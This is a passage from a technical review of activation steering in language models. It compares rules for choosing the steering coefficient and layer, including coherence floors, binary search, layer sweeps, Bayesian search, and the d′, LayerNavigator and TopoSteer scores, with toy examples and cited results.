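| Rule | Chosen α | Behaviour | Coherence |
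|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value before visible breakdown | 6 | 66 | 52 |
| Highest behaviour score above the floor | 3 | 58 | 88 |
| Binary search to the target coherence | 4.1 | 73 | 80 |

### The largest value before breakdown

This rule needs no judge model. The experimenter raises α until the replies repeat themselves or ignore the prompt, then goes back one step. The rule can set α too high, because the replies get worse before they obviously break down. In the example, it selects α = 6, although α = 5 gives more of the behaviour and more coherent text.

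Taimeskhanov and colleagues use the breakdown point more cautiously, as an upper limit. They suggest finding the coefficient at which probability concentrates on a few tokens or the output stops depending on the prompt, then searching below it for the best one. Both signs can be measured without a judge. Measuring the second requires only giving the steered model several unrelated prompts and comparing its next-token probabilities.

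The rule also fails when the steps between coefficients are too large. If Louapre had tried only 0, 5, 10 and 15, the sweep would have jumped from a strength with almost no effect to one where the output was starting to turn into gibberish. The rule might then have selected α = 5, and the vector would have seemed not to work. A second, finer sweep between the last good value and the first broken one takes little extra work and avoids this error.

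### The highest behaviour score above a coherence floor

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to Llama-3.3-70B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They instructed the model to be dishonest or dismissive through system prompts, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. They looked for the highest trait score among settings that kept at least 90 percent of the coherence the model has with a benign system prompt and no steering.

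For ordinary steering with a fixed coefficient, they tried α from 1 to 5 in whole steps. This grid was coarse, because each step moved the activations by the full distance between the two class averages along the steering direction. They selected α = 4 at layer 26 for honesty and α = 2 at layer 29 for compassion. Honesty rose from 24 to 75 and compassion from 25 to 78, with coherence at 89 and 87 respectively.

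Those coherence scores missed a lot of damage. At the selected settings, the model already did worse on MMLU, MT-Bench (which tests multi-turn conversation) and AlpacaEval (which compares replies to general instructions). The judge rated only fluency, structure, grammar and relevance, so a fluent wrong answer could still score well. A capability budget, which is a separate limit on benchmark losses, is meant to catch this kind of harm.

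Damage can also build up over a conversation. Herbster and colleagues chose their settings on single replies and then ran conversations of five or ten turns. Replies steered with a fixed coefficient repeated earlier sentences and phrases more than replies steered with the two adaptive methods, and in the compassion conversations they became less coherent from turn to turn.

Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, met a similar problem in an art installation. Their model continued a sea story indefinitely from its own output, and steering made the prose calmer or stormier. They had a judge filter out incoherent settings because their measure of storminess could give nonsense a top score. The filter looked only at single continuations, and long runs still degenerated. In those runs, a judge marked 50 percent of passages as degenerate even without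 steering, and ordinary steering raised this to 65 percent.

The choice of floor is arbitrary. In the invented scores, a floor of 90 selects α = 2, 80 selects α = 4, and 70 selects α = 5. Lowering the floor from 90 to 70 raises the behaviour score from 35 to 78 with the same model and vector.

The choice of coherence floor also matters in Herbster and colleagues' results. Their compassion setting added the vector at every token and scored 78 for compassion and 87 for coherence. Adding the same vector only while the model wrote its reply scored 62 and 93. Unsteered coherence was 94, so both settings pass a floor of 90 percent of that score (84.6), but only the reply-only setting passes a floor of 95 percent (89.3).

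The coherence floor also depends on the baseline used. Under the dismissive system prompt, the unsteered model's coherence was 88. Ninety percent of that is 79.2, a noticeably lower floor than 84.6. "90 percent of baseline" is therefore ambiguous unless the report specifies the baseline.

### Binary search to a target coherence

The third rule is mainly for comparing steering methods. If one method scores 72 for behaviour and another scores 58, the second may simply have used a smaller coefficient. In the invented scores, the same vector gives 72 at α = 4 and 58 at α = 3. Choosing each method's coefficient so that all methods have the same coherence removes this source of difference.

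Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, did this for personality traits such as sycophancy. Their search starts with α between 0 and 10 and tests the midpoint. If the replies are more coherent than the target, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. After ten halvings, the range is just under 0.01 wide. They then interpolate the trait score at the target coherence from the scores at the nearest tested coherence levels above and below it.

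With the invented scores, a starting range of 0 to 8 and a target coherence of 80, the search first tests α = 4. Coherence there is 81, so the search moves up. It then tests 6 and 5, where coherence is 52 and 70, and moves down both times. Further steps, with coherence interpolated between the rows of the table, converge on about 4.1. Because the search reaches the right region in a few tests, it finds a precise coefficient with far fewer tests than a fine grid over the whole range.

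The coherence target is still a choice, and it can change which method scores best. Heyman and Vandeputte compared several ways of building a vector for constant steering at one layer, first at a coherence of 80 and then at the coherence of the replies the model gave when simply prompted to show the trait. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the difference in means came first at a coherence of 80, with a trait score of 74.8, while the vectors trained by gradient descent scored between 69.5 and 73.5. At the coherence of prompted replies, the difference in means came last with 34.8, and the trained vectors scored between 48.8 and 52.3.

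Two methods matched at a coherence score of 80 may also differ widely in how often their answers are true, because the judge's instructions in this experiment allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 if it is coherent.

Binary search also assumes that coherence falls steadily as α rises, and it never returns to a half it has discarded. Noise does the most harm where the curve is nearly flat. In the invented scores, the correct choice for a target of 93 is α = 1.5. If noise lowers the measured coherence at α = 1 from 94 to 92.5, the search discards every value above 1 and ends with a behaviour score of at most 18 instead of about 26.

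Because the search uses only coherence, it can also select a coefficient that is too strong. A target of 52 leads to α = 6 and a behaviour score of 66, although α = 5 is better on both scores. A coherence floor of 52 would have selected α = 5, because that rule compares the behaviour scores of all the coefficients that pass. Plotting behaviour against coherence for every tested coefficient shows such cases and lets readers apply their own floor or target.

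## Choosing a layer by depth or by testing every layer

All three coefficient rules apply to a layer that has already been chosen. People usually choose the layer either by a rule of thumb that favours the middle of the model or by testing every layer.

### The argument for middle layers

The argument starts from the claim that early layers do not yet represent the behaviour. The model has combined little information across tokens by that point, so the activations mostly reflect individual words. A direction for something as abstract as flattery may not exist there.

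The argument against late layers is that too little computation remains after them for a push to affect, because most of what the model will write is already determined. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) applies this to persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits. If such a vector enables certain later computations, adding it after the model's path is set should not redirect the model. The best layer must then lie between the early and late layers.

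Even if both claims are true, they set only two limits: the depth at which the behaviour becomes available and the depth at which the model has finished using it. These limits need not be equally far from the midpoint or the same for every behaviour.

### Early layers

Panickssery and colleagues looked for the lower limit by plotting activations from the positive and negative copies of their questions in two dimensions. The two groups began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the model. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, the separation was absent at layer 9 but visible at layer 10.

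*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested the same claim by steering. Yang, Zehr and colleagues built a sycophancy vector at every layer of three chat models and added each vector at its own layer, with three positive and three negative coefficients. They scaled each addition by the spread of that layer's activations along the vector. On 300 held-out questions, they measured the log-odds of the sycophantic answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its average probability. The total shift below is the largest increase from positive steering plus the largest decrease from negative steering. The last two rows are calculated from their layer-by-layer results.

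| | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total shift in layers 0 to 8 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Best layer (fractional depth) | 15 (0.43) | 13 (0.42) | 12 (0.39) |
| Total shift at the best layer | 1.43 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Total shift one layer earlier, one later | 0.40, 1.14 | 0.14, 0.03 | 0.78, 0.72 |
| Layers with at least half the best shift | 15–17 | 13, 30 | 9–15, 28 |
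| Winner if only every fifth layer is tested | 15 | 30 | 15 |

Steering at layer 8 or earlier had almost no effect in any of the models. At layer 15 of SmolLM3, negative steering lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.83 to about 0.56.

These results show that a vector built and added at an early layer doesn't work, but they don't show which of the two steps fails. Panickssery and colleagues separated the steps by taking the vector from layer 13 and adding it at other layers. It still worked at earlier layers, and at some it had a larger effect than at layer 13. Early layers may therefore be bad places to build a vector but acceptable places to add one. Part of the larger effect may arise because the vector is stronger relative to the activations at those layers.

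### Late layers

In the same experiment, the effect of the layer-13 vector dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model has by then used the relevant information for further processing. In Tülu 3, the total shift fell similarly, from 0.76 at layer 15 to 0.25 at layer 16. The residual stream grows gradually, so its growth can't easily explain a threefold fall between neighbouring layers.

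*Steering at the Source* (2026) suggests that a layer can represent a trait without being a good place to steer it. The direction of its persona vectors changed at one layer and then stayed stable to the end of the model. But steering the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward steps strongly amplified most traits at only one attention layer in each model, layer 20 in a Qwen model and layer 14 in a Llama model. Steering the full residual stream may give a wider useful range, because the stream carries the outputs of all earlier layers.

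Other results count against a general rule that late steering fails. Wu and colleagues, as described earlier, found the largest effects in late layers when they steered toward concepts such as Paris. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched for the best layer and coefficient for 20 concepts in three models. ("Rank-1" means steering along a single direction.) Most of the best layers were near the middle, but not all:

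| Model | Where most of the best layers were | Fractional depth | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14–19 (15 concepts) | 0.54–0.73 | 2, 24, 25, 25, 25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28–39 (18 concepts) | 0.45–0.63 | 42, 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24–45 (19 concepts) | 0.30–0.56 | 5 |

The four late exceptions in Gemma 2 2B were hedging and frequent references to Google, charts and the Golden Gate Bridge. All four depend heavily on word choice. Steering near the output can raise particular words' scores directly, so it may not need much further computation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same four concepts had their best layers between depths of about 0.43 and 0.56 in the other two models.

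The Golden Gate result is unlikely to be a fluke of one search. Unrestricted searches in Gemma 2 2B repeatedly chose layers 24 and 25 and scored between 53 and 59. When Robertson and colleagues limited the search to 15 other layers, the best scores were 46 to 48. The score averages a concept rating and a coherence rating, so a fluent reply that never mentions the bridge would get about 47. Steering at those 15 layers therefore achieved almost nothing.

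The exceptions at very early layers are less convincing. The best layer for a professional tone was layer 2 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 5 in Llama 3.3 70B. Chat models usually write formally anyway, so steering with hardly any effect could have scored well.

Middle-layer steering has also failed to change some factual completions. In a comparison of behaviour and capability, the selected relative depths were about 0.35–0.52 in three models but 0.63–0.70 in Qwen2.5. The middle is a good place to start, but a vector that fails there is not necessarily useless.

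### The Contrastive Activation Addition sweep

The alternative is to test every layer, as Panickssery and colleagues did for their method, Contrastive Activation Addition. For each layer of Llama 2 Chat in turn, they added that layer's own vector with α = 1 and α = −1 and measured how much the model's answers to 50 held-out multiple-choice questions changed. They then chose the layer with the largest effect and tried other coefficients there. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) repeated the sweep over every layer for refusal in the 7B, 13B and 70B models.

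In the 7B model, the best region was "layer 13 and adjacent layers", a fractional depth of about 0.42. In the 13B model it was usually layer 14 or 15, or about 0.36 to 0.38. The effects of all the behaviours peaked at similar layers, which helps explain why a single default layer seemed reasonable. Panickssery and colleagues plot the width of the region but give no number for it. They evidently did not think the exact layer was critical, since they ran one 13B experiment at layer 13 and another at layer 14.

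They also warn that the constant coefficient could have affected which layer looked best, because they rescaled the vectors to the same length across behaviours but not across layers.

A score that combines positive and negative steering can also hide that a layer works mainly in one direction. At layer 12 of Tülu 3, the best layer by total shift, negative steering lowered the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by 0.93, but positive steering raised them by only 0.10. At layer 28, negative steering lowered them by 0.31 and positive steering raised them by 0.21. On this evidence, layer 12 is the better choice for reducing sycophancy, and layer 28 for increasing it, perhaps to test a detector.

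Yang and colleagues also tried a balanced rule, which scores each layer by the smaller of its two effects. It selected layers 16, 26 and 28 in the three models, instead of 15, 13 and 12. But when a judge rated open-ended replies for sycophancy at every third layer, layer 15 had the largest effect in all three models, which gives little support to the later choices. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the two rules to the multiple-choice format.

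Testing only some of the layers saves time. Robertson and colleagues tested every fifth layer in their first sweep. They cite *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues on character traits, as one of the precedents for searching at fixed intervals. The citation does not show which score Chen and colleagues used to pick their final layer.

A sweep that skips layers can miss the best one if the useful region is narrow. In OLMo 3, layer 13 had a total shift of 0.66, but its neighbours had only 0.14 and 0.03. A sweep of layers 0, 5, 10 and so on would have selected layer 30, with a shift of 0.35. In Tülu 3, where seven adjacent layers had at least half the best shift, the same sweep would have selected layer 15 and kept about three quarters of the best shift. Nobody knows how wide the region is before the sweep, so it makes sense to test the neighbours of the best few layers before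 choosing one.

### Copying a layer number from another model

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested how well steering methods carry over to new models, using up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used function vectors and task vectors rather than differences in means. Both are meant to make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms or translating words, without worked examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and is added to the residual stream. A task vector is the residual stream vector from a prompt with worked examples, and replaces the stream at one layer.

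The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. With task vectors, Da Silva and colleagues had only the layer to choose. Even at the best layer, accuracy in 31 percent of model-task combinations was less than half of what the model reached with five worked examples.

With the default strength and number of heads, function vectors reached at least 90 percent of the five-example accuracy in 20 percent of combinations. Searching over more strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52 percent. Both figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best result from the search, but they show how much a default setting can understate what a vector can do.

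The third method they tested, DoLa, adds no vector. It compares the model's final predictions with those of an earlier layer, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges gradually with depth. At its best settings, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 0.26 to 0.32 in Llama 7B. It left Llama 3 8B unchanged at 0.32 and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 0.44 to 0.39. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through the early layers, then jumped at the same layer. If the depth of this jump differs between models, the layer at which steering comes too late probably differs too.

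Robertson and colleagues argue that poor steering results often come from a bad choice of layer and coefficient rather than a bad vector. The improvement in function vectors supports this claim, but some models responded at no layer, which suggests that search cannot make every method work. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the number of layers, the attention design, the vocabulary size and other features, and found no clear pattern. There is therefore no known formula for using a good layer in one model to predict a good layer in another.

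Fractional depth is still a better starting point than a raw layer number. Layer 13 of a 32-layer model corresponds to about layer 33 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. Searching within five layers of that estimate would have found the best layer for 12 of the 20 concepts that Robertson and colleagues tested in that model. The best layers for the other eight include 5, 24 and 45.

Copying a layer choice between a base model and its chat version looks safer. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the best layer was the same in both versions for OLMo 3 (layer 13) and for Tülu 3 and its base model, Llama 3.1 8B (layer 12), but in SmolLM3 it moved from layer 18 to 15.

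### Choosing the layer first or searching both together

Choosing the layer before the coefficient takes far fewer runs than testing every combination. With 32 layers and six coefficients, testing every layer at one coefficient and then the other five coefficients at the chosen layer takes 37 runs, compared with 192 for every combination.

The cheaper search can miss the best setting, as in this invented example. The scores combine behaviour and coherence.

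| Layer | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| 13 | 48 | 55 | 42 | 20 |
| 16 | 35 | 58 | 70 | 52 |
| 20 | 20 | 33 | 49 | 60 |

At α = 1, layer 13 scores highest, at 48. Trying other coefficients at layer 13 raises the score to 55 at α = 2, and the search stops there. The best setting is layer 16 with α = 3, which scores 70, but the search had ruled out layer 16 because it scored poorly at α = 1.

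Using the same relative strength at every layer makes this error less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

Alternating between choosing a layer and choosing a coefficient can improve the result with little extra compute. After finding α = 2 at layer 13, the experimenter can compare the layers again at α = 2. Layer 16 now scores highest, at 58, and trying other coefficients there leads to the score of 70. Alternation can still get stuck at a setting where changing only the layer or only the coefficient doesn't raise the score, but changing both would. Starting again from a different coefficient somewhat reduces this risk.

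Another compromise is to use a first sweep to find a promising region, then test every combination inside it. The region can be too narrow. In the example, a contiguous five-layer window around layer 13 would cover layers 11 to 15 and miss layer 16. Raj's nine-layer window would include it, since it would cover layers 9 to 17.

Testing every combination of layer and coefficient is practical when scoring takes little compute. Hundia and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues tested six coefficients at every layer, which took about 5 GPU-hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 to 24 for each of the larger ones.

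Testing every layer takes much longer when the outputs are free text. With Llama 3.3 70B, Robertson and colleagues needed about five and a half minutes to generate and judge 100 replies for one setting, using two GPUs for the steered model. At that rate, testing 80 layers with nine coefficients each would take about 66 hours per concept.

### Bayesian search on a fixed budget

Robertson and colleagues therefore gave each search a budget of 50 settings, which takes less than five hours at the same rate. They used Tree-structured Parzen Estimation, a form of Bayesian optimisation. After a few initial trials, it divides the tested settings into a high-scoring group and the rest. It estimates which layers and coefficients are typical of each group, then tries a setting that is more typical of the high-scoring group than of the rest. It updates the estimates after each new result.

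On average, a search over all layers needed 13.7 trials to reach 95 percent of the best score it would find. The standard deviation was 10.7 trials, because steering worked over a broad range of settings for some concepts and only a narrow range for others. Using the activations to select 15 promising layers first reduced the average to 8.2 trials.

These figures measure how quickly a search approached its own best result, not the best possible one, so a search that never found a narrow peak could still appear fast.

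In Gemma 3 27B, the Bayesian search overtook a fixed grid after about 15 trials on average. The grid had 39 settings, which combined every fifth layer with coefficients of 1, 2 and 3. But the Bayesian search could use any layer and coefficients up to 4.5. For 8 of the 20 concepts, the best known coefficient in this model was above 3, outside the grid's range. Some of the Bayesian search's advantage therefore comes from its wider range rather than from how it chose its trials. A random search over the same range would help separate these two effects.

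For a first attempt at a new behaviour, 50 free-text trials are usually better used on a joint search over layers and coefficients than on testing 50 layers at one coefficient, because the joint search can try a larger coefficient at a layer that needs it. With a multiple-choice metric and a small model, a full grid of layers and coefficients is simpler and also shows how wide the useful range is.

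### Steering several layers at once

Some methods add vectors at several layers at once. A 32-layer model has 28 windows of five adjacent layers, so testing them all takes no longer than testing each layer alone. Searching over windows is also less likely to miss a narrow peak, such as layer 13 in OLMo 3.

But five pushes are much stronger than one. The residual stream carries each push forward, so the later ones add to it. If k pushes have the same length m and the cosine between any two is c, their sum has length

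m·√(k + k(k − 1)c)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering vectors from nearby layers are more similar than those from distant layers. If five vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.8 between each pair, their sum is √21, or about 4.6, times as long as one vector. Five pushes at a relative strength of 0.1 would then add up to about 0.46, ignoring the growth of the residual stream and changes made by the layers in between.

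Later layers can strengthen the effect further. Suppose the difference in means is (2, 0) at layer 13, and layer 14 normally adds another (0.4, 0) when the behaviour is present. The difference in means at layer 14 is then (2.4, 0). If layer 14 responds to the steered stream as it would to the real behaviour, adding (2, 0) at layer 13 produces the full shift of (2.4, 0) at layer 14. Adding the layer-14 vector as well doubles the shift to (4.8, 0), because the vector at each layer already includes most of what the earlier layers contributed.

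A five-layer window and a single layer should therefore not be compared at the same α. If the window does better, the reason may be that the total steering was stronger, and if it produces gibberish, a smaller coefficient might work well. To make the comparison fairer, the experimenter can run the model on the same text with and without steering and measure the distance between the two residual streams just after the last steered layer. Dividing that distance by the stream's usual norm gives a relative strength for the whole window. The experimenter can then adjust the coefficients until the window and the single layer have the same relative strength at that depth.

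## Choosing a layer from activations alone

Testing a layer requires running the steered model, but building the steering vector already produces activations at every layer. Several methods try to choose the layer from these activations, without running the steered model. If they worked reliably, a few minutes of computation on the stored activations could replace most of a sweep.

### Why a classifier is a poor guide

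The simplest method is to train a classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations to detect whether the behaviour is present. An accurate probe shows that the layer contains information about the behaviour, but steering there may still fail.

Billa tested this inference in Gemma-2-2B on five families of prompts with one-token answers, such as "The opposite of hot is". Each family had one target answer, which was "November" for sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The steering vector was the mean activation on prompts with that answer minus the mean on the rest. Billa added it to the activations on the other prompts and measured how much the probability of the target rose.

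The probe was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer in all five families, but steering at early layers had no effect. In the sequence family, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

The sequence family had 10 prompts with the answer "November" and 423 without it. If the probe was sorting these two groups, its 93 percent accuracy was lower than the 97.7 percent it would have reached by always answering "not November". The probe did choose a good layer at least for arithmetic, where its choice gave an increase of 0.113 out of a possible 0.130.

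Another of Billa's measurements supports the conclusion better. A small neural network, trained separately at each layer, adjusted the activation so that the model's own output step would pick the right answer from about 256,000 tokens, where guessing would almost never succeed. For sequences, this method gave the right answer 91 percent of the time at layer 5, yet steering at layer 13 still did nothing. This still does not prove that the model had the answer by layer 5, because the network may have computed "November" from "October" itself.

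The toy model from the first section shows how a behaviour can be readable but not steerable. Suppose its residual stream has a third number that is 1 in impatient examples and 0 in patient ones, while the scores for "now" and "later" still equal the first two numbers. A probe can read impatience perfectly from the third number, but adding to that number doesn't change the scores because no later step uses it.

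### The logit-lens score

Billa instead scores each layer with the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that applies the model's final normalisation and token scoring to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which the correct answer is the most likely token.

The score needs no training and adds about 10 percent to the compute used to run the model once on each prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, the score was zero up to layer 15 for all five families and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

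The table gives the increase in the target's probability from steering at the layer that each rule selects.

| Prompt family | Best layer, found by testing all | Highest logit-lens score | Always layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Word change | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Analogy | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.084 | about 0 (0.084 if the last layer is excluded) | 0.066 |

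The score matches or nearly matches the best layer in four of the five families. It fails for geography because it is highest at layer 25, the last layer, where steering did almost nothing. If the last layer is excluded, the score selects layer 22, the best layer. Billa regards the last layer as anomalous and excludes it in one comparison but not in another. The score therefore succeeds in four or five of the families, depending on whether the last layer is excluded.

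A more serious problem, shown in the last column, is that always steering at layer 24 gives at least 79 percent of the best effect in every family. Most of the score's success in this model therefore comes from choosing a late layer. The score does contain some information beyond depth. Across all layers and families, its correlation with the steering effect was still 0.51 after controlling for depth, although the relation was not statistically significant for geography alone. The vectors for word changes and analogies also came from only four and three target prompts, respectively, and Billa's guidelines warn that fewer than ten may not give a clean direction.

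Billa explains the score by treating the rest of the model as roughly linear. Adding v to the stream then adds v's logits to the output logits, so steering works if v gives the target token a high logit. This approximation should be best near the end of the model, where few layers remain. The score can also be high when v does not favor the target token. For odd and even numbers, the logit lens was right 27 percent of the time, but the target word ranked below more than 13,000 other tokens in v's logits, and steering raised its probability by less than 0.01.

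Billa also tested the score on generated text, using a vector built from 20 prompts with the answer "Paris" and 20 with the answer "London". Steering at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, did not change the completion. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering likewise worked at layer 13 of 16 and failed at layer 8. The generated examples use α = 1 at both depths, so a larger coefficient might have worked in the middle.

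The score requires a single correct token, so it can't be used for most behaviours that people want to steer, such as sycophancy. Billa suggests scoring the first token of a longer answer or a set of acceptable tokens, but has not tested either systematically. Even then, the score would probably choose a poor layer for sycophancy. In the four transformers that Billa examined, it was zero for the first 70 to 80 percent of the model's depth, while Yang and colleagues found the largest effects on sycophancy at about 40 percent.

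For refusal, which has no single correct token, Billa measured how well the steering direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. This separation closely tracked the steering effect across the eight steered layers. The test is stricter than an ordinary probe, which can use any direction in the residual stream, because it uses only the direction that steering will push along.

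### The discriminability index

The discriminability index, d′, is a numerical version of the stricter test that can be computed for any behaviour with contrast pairs. Braun and colleagues introduced it to predict which behaviours respond well to steering, and Hundia and colleagues use it to choose the layer.

The calculation first places every training activation a on the line through the two group averages. Let m be the midpoint between the averages. The position of a on the line is

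κ = 2 · (a − m)·v / ‖v‖²

With this scaling, the average of the positive group is always at 1 and the average of the negative group at −1. The index is the distance between the averages divided by the typical spread within the groups:

d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √(½(var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)))

The numerator is always 2, so d′ depends only on how widely the activations scatter around their own group's average.

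The three contrast pairs in the first section give a small example. The positive activations were (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), the negative ones were (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 2), and v was (2, 0). The midpoint is (3, 2), and the formula for κ reduces to the first coordinate minus 3. The positive activations are therefore at 0, 1 and 2 on the line, and the negative ones at −2, −1 and 0. Each group has a variance of 2/3, which gives

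d′ = 2 / √(2/3) ≈ 2.45

If the activations in each group were half as far from their average, d′ would double to 4.9. The experimenter calculates d′ at every layer and steers only at the layers with the highest values.

Hundia and colleagues compared this shortcut with the full multiple-choice sweep described in the first section, which covered five behaviours in three models. They measured the share of the sweep's improvement over the unsteered model that the shortcut recovered. For example, if accuracy is 0.44 without steering, 0.92 at the layer the sweep chose and 0.84 at the layer with the highest d′, the shortcut recovers 0.40/0.48, or 83 percent.

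They tried all five coefficients at each selected layer, so testing only the top layer takes 5 steered runs instead of 110, and testing the top three takes 15. They chose among the top three layers by validation accuracy.

They repeated the comparison on free text, with three ways of building the vector. Two use replies that the model wrote under opposite system prompts. One of these averages the activations over all the reply's tokens, and the other takes only the last token. The third method uses the last token of the prompt. The medians are over the 15 combinations of behaviour and model.

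| Task and source of the vector | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

These are good results for so few runs, and testing the third layer is clearly worth the extra compute. The top three layers usually include one as good as the layer the sweep chose when vectors are averaged over the reply, which Hundia and colleagues describe as the most common approach.

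Some results were much worse than the medians. In multiple choice, the top layer recovered less than two thirds of the improvement in 5 of the 15 combinations, three of them involving hallucination. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering raised accuracy on hallucination from 0.36 to 0.48 at the top layer, 0.66 at the best of the top three, and 0.80 at the sweep's choice. In free text, trying the top three layers gave a score of only 0.50 for survival instinct in the same model, while the sweep reached 0.76 with a vector averaged over the reply.

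A high d′ does not make the choice of layer more reliable. For hallucination, the maximum d′ was roughly 5 to 10, and the layer with the highest d′ recovered 27 to 63 percent of the improvement. For survival instinct, the maximum was only about 1.7 to 2.5, but the layer chosen the same way recovered 75 to 100 percent.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. With 50 test questions, an accuracy of 0.80 has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The median gap between the top layer and the sweep's choice was 4 points, or two questions. Llama's accuracy on sycophancy was 0.86 without steering, 0.82 at the top layer and 0.88 at the sweep's choice, a range of three questions. The free-text test sets had only 32 prompts each.

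The headline figures also lack a comparison with a simpler method, which is to try five coefficients at a random layer in the same range. The search covered layers 10 to 31, which excludes the early layers where steering usually fails, so this simpler method might also recover a good part of the improvement, especially for behaviours with a wide useful region.

### LayerNavigator

*LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) mainly addresses steering several layers at once. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers, too many to test. The method scores each layer from the activations used to build the vector, then steers at the highest-scoring layers. The paper reports better alignment with the intended behaviour than existing strategies achieved.

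The score is the sum of two parts, discriminability and consistency. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, give discriminability as

D = B / (B + W)

B is the variation between the two group averages along the steering direction, and W is the variation within the groups along the same direction. Consistency is the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's difference. It is 1 if all the differences point the same way.

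In the toy example, the group averages are at 1 and −1 and the variance within each group is 2/3, so D = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. The three differences, (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, 0), have cosines of 0.89, 0.89 and 1 with v, which gives a consistency of 0.93. The total is 1.53.

Discriminability and d′ are almost the same measure. If the two groups are the same size and both measures use the same activations, then

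D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

In the toy example, d′² is 6, and 6/10 is 0.6. A layer with a higher d′ would therefore always have a higher D. In practice the two rankings can differ somewhat, because LayerNavigator first divides each coordinate of the activations by its standard deviation. Still, testing discriminability alone is close to testing d′.

### TopoSteer and the case for spread

TopoSteer starts from the difference within each pair and does not use the distance between the two groups. The toy example illustrates one reason to do this. Along the steering direction, the three pairs go from 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. Every pair moves by 2, so the steering vector has the right length for all of them. But the questions start at different values, which makes the groups overlap and lowers d′. Subtracting within pairs removes this variation between questions.

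The method treats the differences as points and connects them with lines of the smallest possible total length, a structure called a minimum spanning tree. That total length is the layer's score. Without the division by standard deviations, which TopoSteer also uses, the toy differences lie at (2, −1), (2, 0) and (2, 1). Two lines of length 1 connect them, so the score is 2. If the second coordinates were −2, 0 and 2, the score would be 4, but the steering vector would still be (2, 0).

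The method selects the layer with the longest tree, where the differences are most spread out. This can rank layers in the opposite order from discriminability. In a constructed example, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues keep the group averages fixed and quadruple the variation around them. Discriminability falls from 0.98 to 0.78, while tree length rises from 4.8 to 19.2. They prove that the two measures always move in opposite directions under this kind of change.

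The proof shows only that the rankings can disagree. It doesn't show that the layer with more spread is better for steering, and there is reason to expect it to be worse. In the identity that Im and Li used to justify the difference in means, the spread of the differences equals the error that remains with the best single vector, so a single vector fits the individual pairs less well at a layer with more spread.

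Spread may still be useful for excluding early layers. The experiments used yes-or-no questions, and at layer 0 the differences formed two tight clumps, one for questions where "Yes" matched the behaviour and one for questions where "No" did. The model had not yet combined the answer with the question, so every difference was essentially "Yes" minus "No" or the reverse. The clumps widened with depth. Low spread can therefore be a sign that the model has not yet processed the behaviour, but this does not provide a way to choose between two later layers.

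A tree can also be long because one long line connects two separate clusters of pairs. The average difference may then point into the gap between the clusters and fit neither. TopoSteer therefore also reports the longest line's share of the total length, and a large share is a warning to inspect the pairs.

### Testing the scores against random layers

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues compared the scores on six traits, including conscientiousness and religiosity, in five Llama and Qwen models. They used about 700 pairs per trait to build the vectors and score the layers, and 100 other examples for testing. They always used α = 1 and steered at one, two or three layers. For comparison, they steered at random layers from the middle third of the model.

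The following results are for Llama-8B steered at one layer. They give the average probability of the answer that matches the trait.

| How the layer was chosen | Probability of matching answer (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 77.6 |
| Discriminability alone | 79.7 |
| Random layer in the middle third | 80.0 |
| LayerNavigator | 81.3 |
| TopoSteer | 83.4 |

Choosing the layer by discriminability did no better here than using a random middle layer. TopoSteer improved on the unsteered model by 5.8 points, more than twice the improvement from the random layer.

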